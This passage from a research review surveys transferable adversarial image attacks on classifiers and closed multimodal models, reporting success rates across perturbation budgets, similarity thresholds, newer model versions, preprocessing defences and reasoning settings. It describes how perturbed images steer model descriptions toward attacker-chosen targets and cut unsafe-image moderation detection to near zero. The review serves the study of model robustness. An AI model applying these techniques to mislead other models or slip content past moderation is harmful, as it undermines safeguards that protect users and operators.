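As in the laboratory, the advantage of single-step attacks may not hold over MI-FGSM or its successors, which were not among the nine attacks tested. FGSM also changes the image more than PGD does within the same budget. Across attacks, the misclassification rate correlated above 0.8 with the overall size of the change, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one pixel value. The budget was fixed at 0.1, so the weaker correlation does not mean that budgets are unimportant.

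The evidence on depth is mixed. Adversarial examples made with VGG-16 caused 7.8 points more error than those made with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best, but a single VGG-16 whose examples transferred unusually well could produce the same pattern. For faces, ResNet-50 was about two points worse than ResNet-18, which agrees with the laboratory finding.

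Pretraining the source model lowered the misclassification rate for objects by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues argue that a single idea of "similarity" between source and target cannot explain both changes. Both are small compared with the effects of the service, which explains 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of attack, which explains another 24%.

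### Steering a description towards a chosen image

Multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in free text, so they have no fixed list of labels. Closed models are available only through their developers' services. To test them, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, paired each photograph $x_k$ with an unrelated one, $z_k$, that the attacker wants the model to describe. The success rate over $n$ pairs is

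$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s\left(c(x_k^{adv}),\,c(z_k)\right) > 0.5\right]$$

Here $c$ is the target model's description of an image, and $s$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1 that another model, GPT-4o, gives to the two descriptions. A score just above 0.5 means the descriptions share the same main subject, but some details are missing or different.

This is much harder to achieve than a wrong label. If the altered photograph shows a dog and the attacker wants the model to describe a fire hydrant, a description of a cat counts as a failure. Coincidental matches add little to the success rate, since four weaker attacks in the same test succeeded on at most 1% of images for every closed model. The closest laboratory measure is targeted success, which was rare with a single source model in the 2016 study of ImageNet networks.

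Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used a similar measure with a different attack. The table compares mean success rates, in percent. Yuan and colleagues' rates are for 100 image pairs on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nie and colleagues' rates are for Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5.

| Budget | Yuan and colleagues, three models | Nie and colleagues, six models |
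|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0 | – |
| 8/255 | 28.3 | 47.7 |
| 12/255 | – | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 60.0 | 81.4 |
| 32/255 | 80.0 | – |

Success rises steeply with the budget, as it does in the laboratory. It also varies widely between models. On 1,000 pairs at 16/255, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. Both attacks combined three source networks. With only one, the mean success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack fell from 60.0% to 14.3%.

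The similarity threshold matters as much as the budget. The next table applies four thresholds to the same 1,000 pairs at 16/255.

| Similarity above | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Most papers use a threshold of 0.5, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which tests GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses 0.3. At 0.3, the two descriptions may be only loosely related.

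Different teams get fairly similar results when they test the same attack on the same model. Three 2026 papers tested M-Attack, an older method, on GPT-5.4 at 16/255 with a threshold of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues report a rate of 23.4%, and Nie and colleagues report 29.1%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports 21.9%, even though it used more source networks.

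### Newer model versions

That last paper also tested five newer models in August 2026, using the same 1,000 image pairs it had used for its earlier targets. The table gives the percentage success rates at 16/255 for two existing attacks and the paper's own, IAU-FOA.

| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
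| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The GPT-5.6 models resist all three attacks better than GPT-5.5 does. Claude Opus 5 is slightly harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash is, if anything, slightly easier to fool than 3.5 Flash. The newest attack succeeds more often on each GPT-5.6 model than either older attack does on GPT-5.5, so better attacks have more than cancelled out the improvement.

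Two other studies found newer OpenAI models harder to fool. With a threshold of 0.8, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 54.3% of images for GPT-4o and 17.7% for GPT-5.4. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether an altered image and caption match. One attack succeeded 69.0% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 32.9% on GPT-5 Nano. Its rates were 68.6% on GPT-4.1 Mini and 47.4% on GPT-5 Mini.

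Small samples can make an attack look stronger than it is. Across six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on 100 image pairs but 75.0% on 1,000. The attack's settings had been chosen using 100-pair tests, which may explain part of the gap.

### Wrong answers and missed content

An altered image can also make a model answer questions wrongly. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original photographs and gave partial credit for answers. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on images altered with a perturbation budget of 16/255. This drop is closer to a measure of untargeted success than of targeted success, because any wrong answer lowers the score. The attack accounts for 44.6 of the 83.9 points lost on altered images, since the models had already lost 39.3 points on clean ones.

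The effect extends to content moderation. When Nie and colleagues asked models to identify unsafe images in four categories, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

### Image processing and longer reasoning

Rates measured through a commercial service already include the effect of any processing its operator applies. Yuan and colleagues tested additional steps on 100 image pairs with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Without these steps, mean success on their three models was 60.0%. It was 61.0% after JPEG compression, 68.3% after cropping the edges, and 18.0% after a slight blur.

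IAU-FOA withstood smoothing better. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered the attack's mean success rate on six models from 85.5% to 60.5%. JPEG compression lowered it to 80.3%. Undisclosed compression therefore probably offers little protection. Smoothing can help, but it also removes detail that the model needs.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers does not reliably protect it. In Yuan and colleagues' 1,000-pair tests, turning on reasoning changed the attack success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Nie and colleagues found that the rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before it starts to reason, so further reasoning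 builds on the wrong image.
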